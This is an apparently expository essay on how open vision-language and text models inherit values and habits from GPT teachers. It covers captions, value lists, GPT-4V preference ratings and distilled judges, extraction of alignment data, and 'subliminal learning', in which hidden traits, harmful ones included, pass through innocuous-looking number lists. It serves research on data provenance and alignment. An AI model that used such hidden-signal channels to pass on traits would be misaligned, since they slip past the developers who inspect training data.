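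Developers may use such wording partly out of legal caution. OpenAI's terms of use include the common ban on training competing models with its outputs, so a company that names GPT as its teacher could be admitting to a breach. A company that writes only "a powerful captioner" avoids that admission, though the captioner may well have been an open model. Plenty of academic groups name GPT openly, perhaps because they don't regard a research model as a competitor. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, probably has its own terms. Because the ban gives developers a reason not to name GPT, the models with undisclosed teachers are a poor sample from which to guess about the rest.

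Some developers have replaced GPT with another closed model. Annotators for Clark and colleagues wrote 140,000 questions about videos, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers from a caption by an early Molmo2 model. The annotators then accepted each draft or had Claude revise it. Clark and colleagues call their data free of distillation because no closed model processed the videos. But Claude supplied the first wording of every answer, and an annotator who only has to accept a draft will probably leave most of its small choices unchanged. Their list of existing video question sets also includes LLaVA-Video, so the claim depends partly on which LLaVA-Video questions they used.

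The other replacement for GPT is an open teacher model. Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-VL for their reasoning data. *MetaCaptioner* (2025) describes CapFlow, a captioning pipeline built from open models. A model with CapFlow's captions added to its pre-training data scored higher on several benchmarks than it did with other synthetic captions. Its scores included 62.5 on MM-Vet and 56.1 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the results suggest good scores no longer require a closed captioner.

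However, an open teacher model may itself have been trained on GPT outputs. The LLaVA-type captioner in *OpenVision 2* could have learned from them through its visual data and also through its language model, Meta's Llama 3, whose training data is not public.

The teachers for the newer releases include GPT, Claude, open models and unnamed models. These releases are examples from the literature, so the proportion using each teacher means little.

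### Detecting a teacher from the outside

If developers don't disclose the teacher, researchers can look for traces of it in the student's answers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests for this. Both use only text, so for a multimodal model they would mostly reveal the training history of its language model.

The first test measures how often a model misidentifies itself. A model trained on ChatGPT's replies may have learned to call itself ChatGPT. Developers usually train their models to give the right name when asked directly, so Lee and colleagues used software that keeps rewording questions about a model's maker, location and technology until some get past that training. GPT-4o-mini then compared the answers with a list of facts about each model. The loose score counts any contradiction, the strict score counts only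 answers in which the model claims to be another known model, and the hard score counts only those of them given to questions without identity-related keywords.

GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave suspicious answers most often, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro almost never did. Lee and colleagues checked the judge by reading samples of 100 cases. For the four models they report, they agreed with 96 to 100% of the judge's strict positives but only 78 to 90% of its loose ones.

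The second test measures how similar each model's answers are to GPT-4o's. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o and each model under test the same questions, and a judge model rated each pair of answers from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar) for style, logic and content. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 3.63.

Together these results make it plausible that many well-known models learned from GPT text, but they can't establish it for any one model. Public web pages now contain many ChatGPT conversations, so a developer can train on GPT text without collecting it from GPT directly. Lee and colleagues think this may explain why the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, before any training as an assistant, often identifies itself as GPT. A model inherits much the same habits either way, but a count of developers who used GPT as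 a teacher should leave out those whose models only picked up GPT text from the web.

The test itself can also lead a model to claim a false identity. DeepSeek-V3's loose score was 0.34, its strict score 0.25 and its hard score 0.07, so most of its false claims followed questions that already contained a keyword of this kind. Some question templates can lead to role-play, and models also make up facts about themselves. When Lee and colleagues asked who developed "PersonGPT", which they treat as fictitious, the Llama, Gemini and GPT models made up an answer.

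The test can also miss real cases. Microsoft's Phi-4 is known to be distilled from GPT, yet its answers mostly named Microsoft as its developer, alone or with OpenAI. Lee and colleagues suspect that its developers cleaned up the data on identity. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. The strict score of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.211 in the base version to 0.000 in the assistant version. Training on a few thousand examples about a model's name could probably remove this trace without changing how the model judges a moral dilemma, so a clean result is weak evidence about its values.

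False claims don't always refer to GPT. Almost a third of Qwen-Max's false claims referred to Claude, while those from the open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT.

Similarity is also an imperfect measure, because good answers resemble each other whoever wrote them. Claude scored 4.11 on the mathematics questions, well above its overall average, presumably because there are only so many ways to solve a problem correctly. A simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words, ranks the models differently. It puts DeepSeek-V3 close to Doubao, and Phi-4 above the earlier GPT-4o. Lee and colleagues did show that their score rises as a Qwen model trains on GPT-4o-like reference answers. On one set of questions, it rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. But they evaluated the model on the same data it had trained on. This shows that the score can detect copying,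 but it is weaker evidence that the score can detect habits learned from other data.

The two tests can give conflicting results for the same model family. Llama 3.1 had the lowest similarity to GPT-4o, but its 70-billion-parameter base version had a strict identity score of 0.288, higher than any base version of Qwen2.5 in the study. From what I know of these results, neither score is a good reason to move a model from the undisclosed group to the GPT-trained one.

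### Whether developers need GPT data

PixMo, the data used to train Molmo, is the strongest evidence that developers can do without GPT's captions. Deitke and colleagues asked annotators to speak about each image for at least 60 seconds, later 90, guided by seven questions, such as what text is visible and what is in the background. The recordings also proved that nobody had pasted in a closed model's answer. The team collected 1.3 million transcripts for 712,000 images, or more than 21,000 hours of speech at a minute each.

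A language model then turned the transcripts into captions averaging 196 words, removing spoken artefacts and evening out the style. So the observations came from human annotators, but only some of the phrasing is theirs. In one published PixMo caption, for a sketch of a boat, some handwriting "adds an air of authenticity to the artwork". GPT-4 Vision wrote about the baseball crowd in a very similar way. The annotator may have said this phrase, but it looks more like something the language model added.

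To test the effect of using GPT captions instead, Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption the same images and trained another copy of their 7-billion-parameter model on those captions. They compared the versions on caption F1, which measures how accurate and complete a model's captions are, and on average accuracy over eleven benchmarks.

| Captions used in pre-training | Caption F1 | Average accuracy |
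|---|---|---|
| Human speech: raw transcripts and cleaned captions | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| Human speech: cleaned captions only | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| Human speech: raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o, same images | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| ShareGPT4V and a related GPT-4o set, 158,000 other images | 36.3 | 74.9 |

The human captions did slightly better on F1 and the GPT-4o captions slightly better on the benchmarks. The comparison isn't quite even, because the standard Molmo model also learned to produce the raw transcripts, which have no GPT-4o equivalent. When the human data is limited to the cleaned captions, the difference in F1 disappears and GPT-4o's lead on the benchmarks grows to a full point. Human raters also slightly preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions, which won 55% of its comparisons with the standard model, excluding ties. GPT data therefore seems to be a convenience that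 saves a great deal of labour and adds perhaps a point of accuracy. Comparing the same two models would also cleanly test whether models inherit values from GPT data, but nobody has reported doing this.

The choice of images seems to matter more than the source of the captions. The model averaged 74.9 with the ShareGPT captions, the same as a version with no PixMo captions. With a quarter of the PixMo images, a set similar in size to the ShareGPT one, it averaged 76.3. Deitke and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's good result on their images to the images' greater variety and to improvements in GPT-4o.

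*Molmo2* extends the evidence to video. In a study with over 105,000 human ratings, its 8-billion-parameter model ranked fifth of 21, just ahead of Qwen3-VL-8B and five places ahead of GPT-5. It did worse than the best open-weights models on long videos, which Clark and colleagues attribute to a lack of open training data and limited computing power.

GPT-4o had another role in Molmo's development, as the judge behind caption F1. For each of about 1,500 test images, it split the model's caption and several human transcripts into single statements. Precision *P* is the share of the caption's statements that GPT-4o found consistent with the transcripts, and recall *R* is the share of the transcripts' statements that it could match to the caption. With both averaged over all images, the score is

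$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If 80% of a model's statements are consistent but they cover only 40% of what people mentioned, the score is 53, about what Molmo achieved. The score is measured against human transcripts, which may favour a model trained on human speech because annotators produced them in much the same way as the training data. But GPT-4o judges the matches, such as whether "tense spectators" is consistent with "people watching closely".

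Deitke and colleagues used this score to make most of their decisions about model design and pre-training data, and they hardly looked at the benchmarks for most of the project. When they later compared the score with the benchmarks across 22 experiments, the correlation was 0.82, so the score was a useful guide to skill. Relying on it also meant that GPT-4o's judgement helped select the design of a model family whose captions were meant to be independent of GPT-4o.

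## Students trained directly on GPT's value labels and scores

Molmo's developers used GPT-4o's scores to help choose a design, but not as training data. Other developers ask a GPT model which values matter in a situation, how ethical an answer is, or which of two answers is better, and then train the student to give the same judgement. Some transfer is almost certain with this kind of training, whereas a caption conveys a value judgement only if the judgement affects its wording. It is harder to establish how good the teacher's judgements were.

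### GPT-4's lists of values, rights and duties

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that would lay out the considerations on both sides of a decision instead of giving a single moral verdict. They took 31,000 everyday situations that people typed into Delphi, an earlier demo of a model that judges moral questions. For each situation, GPT-4 listed about seven relevant values, rights and duties, explained each one, and labelled it as supporting the act, opposing it or depending on the context. For "telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings", honesty opposes the act and the friend's well-being supports it. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 items, all text.

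The students are versions of Flan-T5, an open text model, with between 60 million and 11 billion parameters. Sorensen and colleagues trained them on four tasks: naming a value that bears on a situation, deciding whether a given value is relevant, deciding whether it supports or opposes the action, and explaining why. They call the result Kaleido. To produce a list of values, Kaleido generates 100 candidates, drops those with low relevance scores and removes near-duplicates.

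Three annotators checked each item in a tenth of the dataset. All three approved 91% of the items and accepted the direction of 87%. When asked to add anything missing, they did so 0.35% of the time.

The annotators' approval shows that GPT-4 rarely lists something silly. It is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because the annotators saw only what GPT-4 had listed, and noticing a missing item is much harder than approving a sensible one. An omission also matters more than a bad item here, because nothing in the training data would teach the student model about the missing item.

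Sorensen and colleagues recruited 613 people from varied social groups to find out whose views the lists represent. The participants gave 31,000 judgements on 683 items, marking whether they agreed with each item and whether a perspective was missing. The researchers found no significant differences between groups. But all the participants lived in the United States, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that the groups hold the same values. The researchers also didn't ask how much weight participants gave each value. Two people who agree that honesty matters when someone lies to a friend can still disagree about whether the lie is wrong, because they give honesty different weight.

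Kaleido does assign weights. In one experiment, its developers added up the items to get an overall verdict on an act *a*:

$$V(a) = \sum_{v} R(v \mid a)\, V(v \mid a)$$

Here $R(v \mid a)$ is the relevance score of item *v*, and $V(v \mid a)$ is its direction. In the example of the lie, the verdict depends on whether honesty or the friend's well-being has the higher relevance score, so the source of these scores matters.

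The relevance task used GPT-4's items for a situation as positive examples and an equal number of items from other situations as negative ones. A perfect classifier trained on this data would learn

$$R(v \mid a) = \frac{p(v \mid a)}{p(v \mid a) + m(v)}$$

where $p(v \mid a)$ is the share of *v* among the items that GPT-4 lists for this situation and $m(v)$ is its share among the items for other situations. Suppose that "safety" makes up 10% of GPT-4's items for some act and 5% elsewhere. Its score is 0.67. An obscure duty that makes up 1% of the items for the same act and 0.01% elsewhere scores 0.99, although GPT-4 is ten times less likely to mention it. The score therefore measures how distinctive an item is in GPT-4's lists, which is some way from how much it matters.

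Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the training target is closer to what GPT-4 would list than to what people find relevant. They collected 18 human judgements on each of 700 items, and these had a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.31 with Kaleido's scores, depending on the model's size. The largest model had the lowest correlation, possibly because its scores were overconfident.

The summed verdicts had mixed success in matching human moral judgements. They matched 75.4% of the labels in the Moral Stories dataset, where always giving the most common answer would match 50.0%. In the Social Chemistry dataset they matched 48.2%, compared with 46.7% for the most common answer. Fitting a small correction to the Social Chemistry labels raised this to 63.0%, so the student had learned more than its raw verdicts showed. Still, people can approve nine in ten of the individual items and disagree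 with the overall verdict.

People also preferred the largest student's lists to GPT-4's in 58.3% of comparisons. The student's lists were a little longer, averaging 8.3 items against 7.0, and length clearly helps. A 3-billion-parameter version won 58.0% of its comparisons when its lists had eleven items and only 39.0% when they had five. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest of the five students wrote the longest lists and won only 32.0%. The filtering step probably helped too, since removing it lowered the win rate even though the lists grew longer.

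### GPT-4V's ratings of multimodal answers

The best-documented case for multimodal models is VLFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4V ratings from *Silkie* (2023). Li, Xie and colleagues began with 80,000 instructions about images. More than half came from two datasets, LLaVA's and a similar one, whose questions GPT models had written from text descriptions. They collected answers to each instruction from four models picked at random from a pool of twelve. They then gave GPT-4V the image and had it rate each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer matches the picture) and ethical considerations (whether it is offensive, biased or harmful).

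The team averaged each answer's three ratings, formed every pair from the four answers and discarded ties. In each remaining pair, the answer with the higher average is labelled chosen and the other rejected. The following are invented ratings for a photograph of a man sitting on a pavement beside a shopping trolley.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Visual faithfulness | Ethical considerations | Average |
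|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A homeless man rests beside everything he owns." | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.67 |
| "A man is sitting next to a shopping trolley." | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4.33 |

The first answer guesses at the man's circumstances and the second doesn't, but the first still ranks higher because its two extra points for helpfulness outweigh the one point it loses for faithfulness.

Li and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen-VL-Chat, on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and named the result Silkie. For a single pair, the loss is

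$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{q_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the image and the question, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $q_\theta$ is the student during training, and $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the student from before training. Each fraction measures how much training has changed the probability of an answer. The function σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how far the student moves from its starting point. A larger β keeps it closer, because a smaller shift in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

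The formula comes from an older two-step method, which first trains a reward model *r* to predict preferences and then adjusts the student to earn high rewards without drifting too far from $q_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With β as the price of drifting, measured by KL divergence, the best possible student $q^*$ satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q^*(y \mid x)}{q_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

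where *Z*(*x*) is a normalising term that doesn't depend on the answer. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as σ of the difference between their rewards. *Z*(*x*) cancels in that difference, which leaves exactly the expression inside the loss. DPO therefore makes GPT-4V's recorded preferences as probable as it can, with the student itself standing in for the reward model.

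For the man on the pavement, with β = 0.1, both fractions are 1 before training, so their logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the "homeless" answer three times as likely and the plain answer half as likely, the logarithms become 1.10 and −0.69, and the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.18. σ(0.18) is 0.54, and the loss is 0.61. This is only slightly lower than before, so training will keep pushing the student in the same direction. The loss also doesn't depend on the gap between the two answers' averages, so a pair with averages of 4.67 and 4.33 counts as much as a pair with 5 and 1.

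The ethics rating rarely determines which answer wins. Eleven of the twelve models averaged more than 4.5 for it, and when both answers in a pair get a 5, it doesn't affect their order. Averaging the ratings could even let a harmful answer win. If an answer that complies with a harmful request got 5, 5 and 1, with ethics last, and a refusal got 1, 4 and 5, the harmful answer would win by 3.67 to 3.33. Li and colleagues list the lack of safety-related feedback as a main limitation of the dataset.

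GPT-4V was both the judge and one of the twelve models being rated. It gave its own answers an average of 4.70, against 3.98 for the runner-up. It was by far the strongest model in the pool, but the team acknowledges that a judge's bias towards answers like its own may have contributed. With random selection, about one pair in six includes an answer by GPT-4V, so Silkie learned to imitate GPT-4V's prose as well as its preferences. The preferences seem to have contributed more to its skill. Silkie's score on the perception part of MME rose from 1440.5 to 1539.6. A version that always treated GPT-4V's answer as the chosen one, regardless of the ratings, reached only 1460.9, and a version that always chose the longest answer fell to 1393.8.

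*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team, tested safety directly by adding red-teaming instructions, which are prompts designed to provoke harmful or biased answers. Training on all 399,400 pairs made no clear difference to safety, which the team attributes to the small number of red-teaming pairs. Training on those pairs alone raised the student's average on a safety benchmark from 5.71 to 7.19. Its score for racial bias rose from 6.38 to 7.89, and its score for resisting images that try to trick it into a harmful answer rose from 2.14 to 5.31. Its perception score did not get worse.

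This is good evidence that GPT-4V's ratings can change how a multimodal student responds to ethically loaded requests. The training and test prompts came from separate parts of the same benchmark, so the change may be smaller on other kinds of request. The study also didn't train a second student on another rater's ratings of the same answers. One of the published examples is a refusal to help create fake news, which a student could learn from almost any rater. To identify what GPT-4V in particular contributed, researchers would need pairs of answers on which reasonable raters disagree.

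### Why agreement with the teacher isn't accuracy

Some students are trained only to judge other models' answers. A closed judge costs money for every verdict, and its owner can change it without notice, so developers train open models to replace it. For *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) collected 105,000 questions, each with a pair of answers drawn from eleven open text models. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair and gave reasons. The researchers then fine-tuned Vicuna, which had already been trained on ChatGPT's replies, on 100,000 of these verdicts.

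JudgeLM reports around 90% agreement with GPT-4, higher than the 82% agreement between people on another benchmark, MT-bench. The comparison is misleading because a student trained on 100,000 of GPT-4's verdicts should be good at predicting more of them, whether or not they are right. PandaLM's separate test set has verdicts from people.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4, JudgeLM's test set | Agreement with people, PandaLM's test set |
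|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7 billion parameters | 81.1% | 65.1% |
| JudgeLM, 13 billion | 84.3% | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM, 33 billion | 89.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | – | 66.5% |

If a teacher is right in a share *a* of cases and the student agrees with it in a share *g*, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from *a* + *g* − 1 to 1 − |*a* − *g*|. With *a* = 0.665 and *g* = 0.890, the range runs from 55.5%, if the student copies all of GPT-4's mistakes and adds its own, to 77.5%, if it departs from GPT-4 only where GPT-4 is wrong. This assumes that the 89% agreement would also hold on PandaLM's questions, which Zhu and colleagues didn't measure. If it does, the largest JudgeLM came close to the 77.5% maximum.

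A student can beat its teacher in this way because some of the teacher's errors are random. GPT-4 changed its verdict in about 14% of cases when the two answers swapped places, while the largest JudgeLM did so in under 9%. Zhu and colleagues had also trained it on pairs in swapped order, so that an answer's position did not predict the verdict. Random errors tend to cancel out over 100,000 examples, but a preference that GPT-4 applies every time does not, and the student learns it as part of the right answer.

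Li and colleagues checked VLFeedback's GPT-4V ratings against human judgements. GPT-4V agreed with people on 76% of 200 ordinary pairs and 71% of 200 red-teaming pairs, while people agreed with each other on 76% and 69% respectively. With samples of 200, each figure could easily be off by six points. More importantly, adding more human raters helps because different people make different mistakes, but GPT-4V alone rated all 399,400 pairs, so any consistent quirk it has runs through the whole dataset.

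GPT judges have improved a lot since then, though unevenly. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), GPT-5.5 was right 97.0% of the time on a test of judging accuracy. But it was right only 63.5% of the time on one part of the test, which accounted for 103 of its 108 errors. OpenAI's open-weights model gpt-oss 120b was right 81.4% of the time on that part and 97.9% overall. A student distilled from GPT-5.5 could agree with it almost perfectly and still be wrong about a third of the time on such cases.

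Distilled judges may also fail on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) concludes that fine-tuning a model on a single judging task turns it into a classifier for that task, overfitted to its training data. Judges with different architectures gave similar results when trained on the same verdicts, so the training data shaped them more than the choice of model did. This is a reason to check who wrote a judge's training verdicts before trusting its scores.

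### A multimodal judge without a teacher

In late 2025, developers of multimodal judges still usually trained them on human preferences or the verdicts of closed models such as GPT and Claude. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, tried to avoid using either. They started from Llama-3.2-11B, an open multimodal model from Meta, and had it produce pairs of answers where they already knew, or could guess, which was better. For captions and other long answers, the model wrote one reply and then another with deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong number or colour. For questions with short answers, it answered 16 times, and the most common answer was treated as the better one.

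The model then judged these pairs and explained its choices. Lin and colleagues kept an explanation only if the model picked the expected answer with the pair shown in either order. They trained the model on the explanations they kept, then repeated the process. After four rounds, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test for multimodal judges, rose from 0.383 to 0.538, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.536) and below GPT-4o (0.624).

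The model's judgement of safety hardly changed, going from 0.317 to 0.329 on a second benchmark where GPT-4o scored 0.668. Lin and colleagues explain that their pairs contained no deliberately harmful or biased answers. Building a pair in which one answer is less ethical also requires a judgement about what counts as unethical, which can come from a person, a written policy or another model. A developer needs no such judgement to turn a correct caption into a wrong one by changing a bus from red to blue.

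GPT also enters the experiment through VL-RewardBench, whose "general" part draws on VLFeedback, where GPT-4V supplied the original preferences. The benchmark combines human-verified labels with model-generated ones, so some of the judge's gain there could reflect agreement with GPT-4V.

### Leakage of a teacher's own alignment data

When GPT-4 lists a duty or GPT-4V marks an answer down as biased, that judgement may come from material OpenAI used to train the model. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that models can repeat such material quite closely. They use "alignment data" to mean any data chosen to steer a model's behaviour or improve particular skills, including mathematics problems as well as examples of safe conduct.

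Barbero and colleagues worked with OLMo 2, an open text model whose training data is public. They gave it only the opening markers of a conversation, up to the one that begins the user's turn, and let it continue. Developers normally introduce these markers in the later stages of training, so the model tends to produce a question and answer like those used in these stages. The researchers generated a million such samples. For each one, they used an embedding model, which converts texts into vectors that can be compared by meaning, to find the closest match among the 939,000 examples in OLMo 2's fine-tuning set.

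Many samples were near copies of training data. In one case the model reproduced a multiple-choice problem and its worked solution but changed all four wrong options. The two versions scored 0.986 for similarity in meaning but 0.699 in a letter-by-letter comparison, too low to count as memorised by the usual standard. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter comparisons miss at least nine-tenths of the repeated material. They then fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 extracted samples. On most benchmarks it roughly matched a model trained on the original data, but it was clearly worse at following precise instructions, scoring 0.50 against 0.66.

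From this, Barbero and colleagues conclude that distillation partly trains the student on the teacher's original data. This remains an inference for GPT teachers, because the study covers only open models and its extraction method needs control over markers that closed services don't expose. The method also let the model invent the question, whereas a developer who wants ratings supplies the question, the image and the answers. Leakage of the teacher's data seems more likely where GPT writes both sides of an exchange, as it did for LLaVA's dialogues.

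Some of the duties in ValuePrism could be close paraphrases of examples that OpenAI's staff or contractors wrote to teach GPT-4 how to discuss moral questions, though only OpenAI has the data to check. If they are, Kaleido learned those people's choices indirectly, through GPT-4, which makes the source of a student model's values harder to identify.

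## Hidden traits passed between models of the same origin

The judgements described so far are all visible in the training data: a woman is called a "mother", a kitchen gets a safety warning, an answer gets a low score for ethics. But a student model can also pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, which is known as subliminal learning. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, named the owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before training.

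If GPT captions worked the same way, reading them would not reveal everything a student model learned from them. The student's starting weights seem to mostly determine whether this can happen.

### From numbers to a favourite animal

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with open text models. The teacher is given a system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, saying that the teacher loves cats and thinks about them all the time. It then continues sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more random three-digit numbers. A filter discards every reply containing anything but correctly formatted numbers.

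The student is a fresh copy of the same model without the cat prompt. It trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal using 50 wordings, 100 times each, and count the answers that contain "cat".

Numbers can suggest cats, because cats are said to have nine lives and 99, 97, 116 spells "cat" in the standard computer code for letters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, therefore removed the sequences that Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged for such associations, but the preference still passed to the student.

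Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and models of the GPT-4.1 class through OpenAI's service. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't say why the GPT models were more susceptible. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when they used code or written reasoning instead of numbers, when they fine-tuned the teacher to have the preference, and when the trait was harmful.

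Training on any list of numbers might change a model's favourite animal, so these studies need a comparison student, trained on numbers that the same model generated without the cat prompt. As another control, Cloud and colleagues changed the student's base model and found that a student of a different origin does not acquire the trait. This suggests that the signal depends on how a particular model is built, since a code for "cat" that worked on any model should have affected this student too.

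### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Suppose the teacher and student both start from the weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss $L_T$, for example one that falls as the model names owls more often. This changes its weights by $\varepsilon\Delta_T$, where $\Delta_T = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ and $\varepsilon$ is small. The student then takes one small step towards reproducing the teacher's output probabilities, on any inputs at all. Cloud and colleagues prove that the student's step cannot point away from the teacher's. Unless the two steps are perpendicular, the student's $L_T$ also falls, so in this example the student names owls more often too.

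The derivation is short if it keeps only the largest terms. For an input *x*, let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to its weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's logits then differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon J_x\Delta_T$. To turn this into a difference in probabilities, multiply it by $H_x = \mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^\top$, where *q* holds the student's probabilities. The gradient with respect to the logits is *q* − *p*, as in the earlier example of the nurse, so with a step size η the student moves by

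$$\Delta_S = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top (p-q)\big] \approx \eta\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x^\top H_x J_x\big]\,\Delta_T$$

Taking the product with the teacher's direction gives

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S \approx \eta\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[(J_x\Delta_T)^\top H_x\, (J_x\Delta_T)\big] \ge 0$$

The bracketed expression is the variance of the logit changes under the probabilities *q*, so it is never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's step left its probabilities on that input unchanged. Since $\Delta_T$ is the direction in which $L_T$ falls fastest, a positive product means the student's step lowers $L_T$.

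A model with two weights shows why a trait may not pass between models of different origins. Its output on a number task is $w_1 + w_2$, and its liking for owls is $w_1$. Raising the teacher's $w_1$ by 0.1 raises both by 0.1. A student that learns to match the teacher's number output by gradient descent raises both weights by 0.05, so its liking for owls also rises by 0.05. A student whose liking for owls is $w_1 - w_2$ makes the same weight changes when it learns the same numbers, but its liking for owls doesn't change. In a real network, the starting weights determine which outputs change together.

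The theorem covers much less than the experiments. It assumes tiny steps, plain gradient descent and a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, or at least on unfiltered samples of its text. The students in the experiments train on filtered text for hundreds or thousands of steps, usually with the Adam optimiser, which scales the step for each weight separately. And a teacher that has only been given a cat prompt has unchanged weights, so there is no $\Delta_T$ for the student to follow. The theorem helps explain subliminal learning, but we can't use it to predict how strong the effect will be or which traits will pass.

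### Where the signal is in the data

Zur, Ying and colleagues suggested in 2025 that certain words and numbers are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher model that favours owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favour owls. Prompting a model with "087" can indeed make it favour owls. But Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found that students still acquired the preference when trained only on tokens without such a link.

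Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of hidden traits to divergence tokens, which occur where two teachers with different traits, given the same preceding text, would write different next tokens. At most positions in a list of numbers, a cat-loving teacher and an owl-loving teacher would write the same digit, so those positions don't show the student which teacher wrote the list. The researchers found that leaving the divergence tokens out of the training loss removes most or all of the transfer.

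The data from a teacher with a preference and a teacher without one may differ only slightly. In a later experiment, one teacher produced the sequence 325 384 338 296 437 and the other produced 325 384 338 296 438. Only the last digit could be a divergence token, and even that difference might be chance, since models often sample their output at random. A student needs thousands of such sequences before the small differences add up.

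### A direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how training on a few digits can give a model a liking for cats. Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. As a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads that list and adds to it. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers added to the list to shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats.

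With *h* for this internal state, they computed one vector for the teacher's prompt and one for the student's training:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{cat}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here *s* is the system prompt and *h* without a subscript is the original model. The two vectors pointed in increasingly similar directions as training went on. For a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

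When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from a cat-loving teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they replaced the cat prompt with $v_{\text{teacher}}$, the numbers still passed on the preference. Undoing the student's change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of its acquired preference. A single direction therefore explains much of the effect, though not all of it, as Blank and colleagues acknowledge.

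If this account is right, a trait should transfer when adding its vector to the original model is enough to produce it. In a test with 16 animals, the vector's effect on the original model and the student's learning of the preference had a correlation of 0.75 for Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's answers, and students did not learn those preferences either. Peacocks were an exception, since that vector worked well but the student needed ten passes through the data instead of two.

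The same account may explain why a different base model blocks the effect. A vector for "cat" also has side effects on unrelated output, such as which digits the model tends to produce, and these vary from model to model. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using ten traits. They added a trait vector to the model it came from and measured whether that model got better at predicting text that either model had written under a prompt for the trait. The vectors helped most reliably on text from the same model. OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers and had no effect on its predictions of Qwen's ordinary text. The vectors did help across two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained as an assistant and the other for long reasoning.

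This evidence is indirect because it measures prediction, not a student's preferences after training. But it fits the failed transfers that Cloud and colleagues reported, and the OLMo pair suggests that two models with a common start can still share the relevant directions after quite different training.

### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these students were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. Instead of changing a large weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

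$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ is a *d* × *k* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, where *r* is the rank. α sets the size of the update. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning changes 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. At that rank, the update can change the matrix's output in at most eight independent directions.

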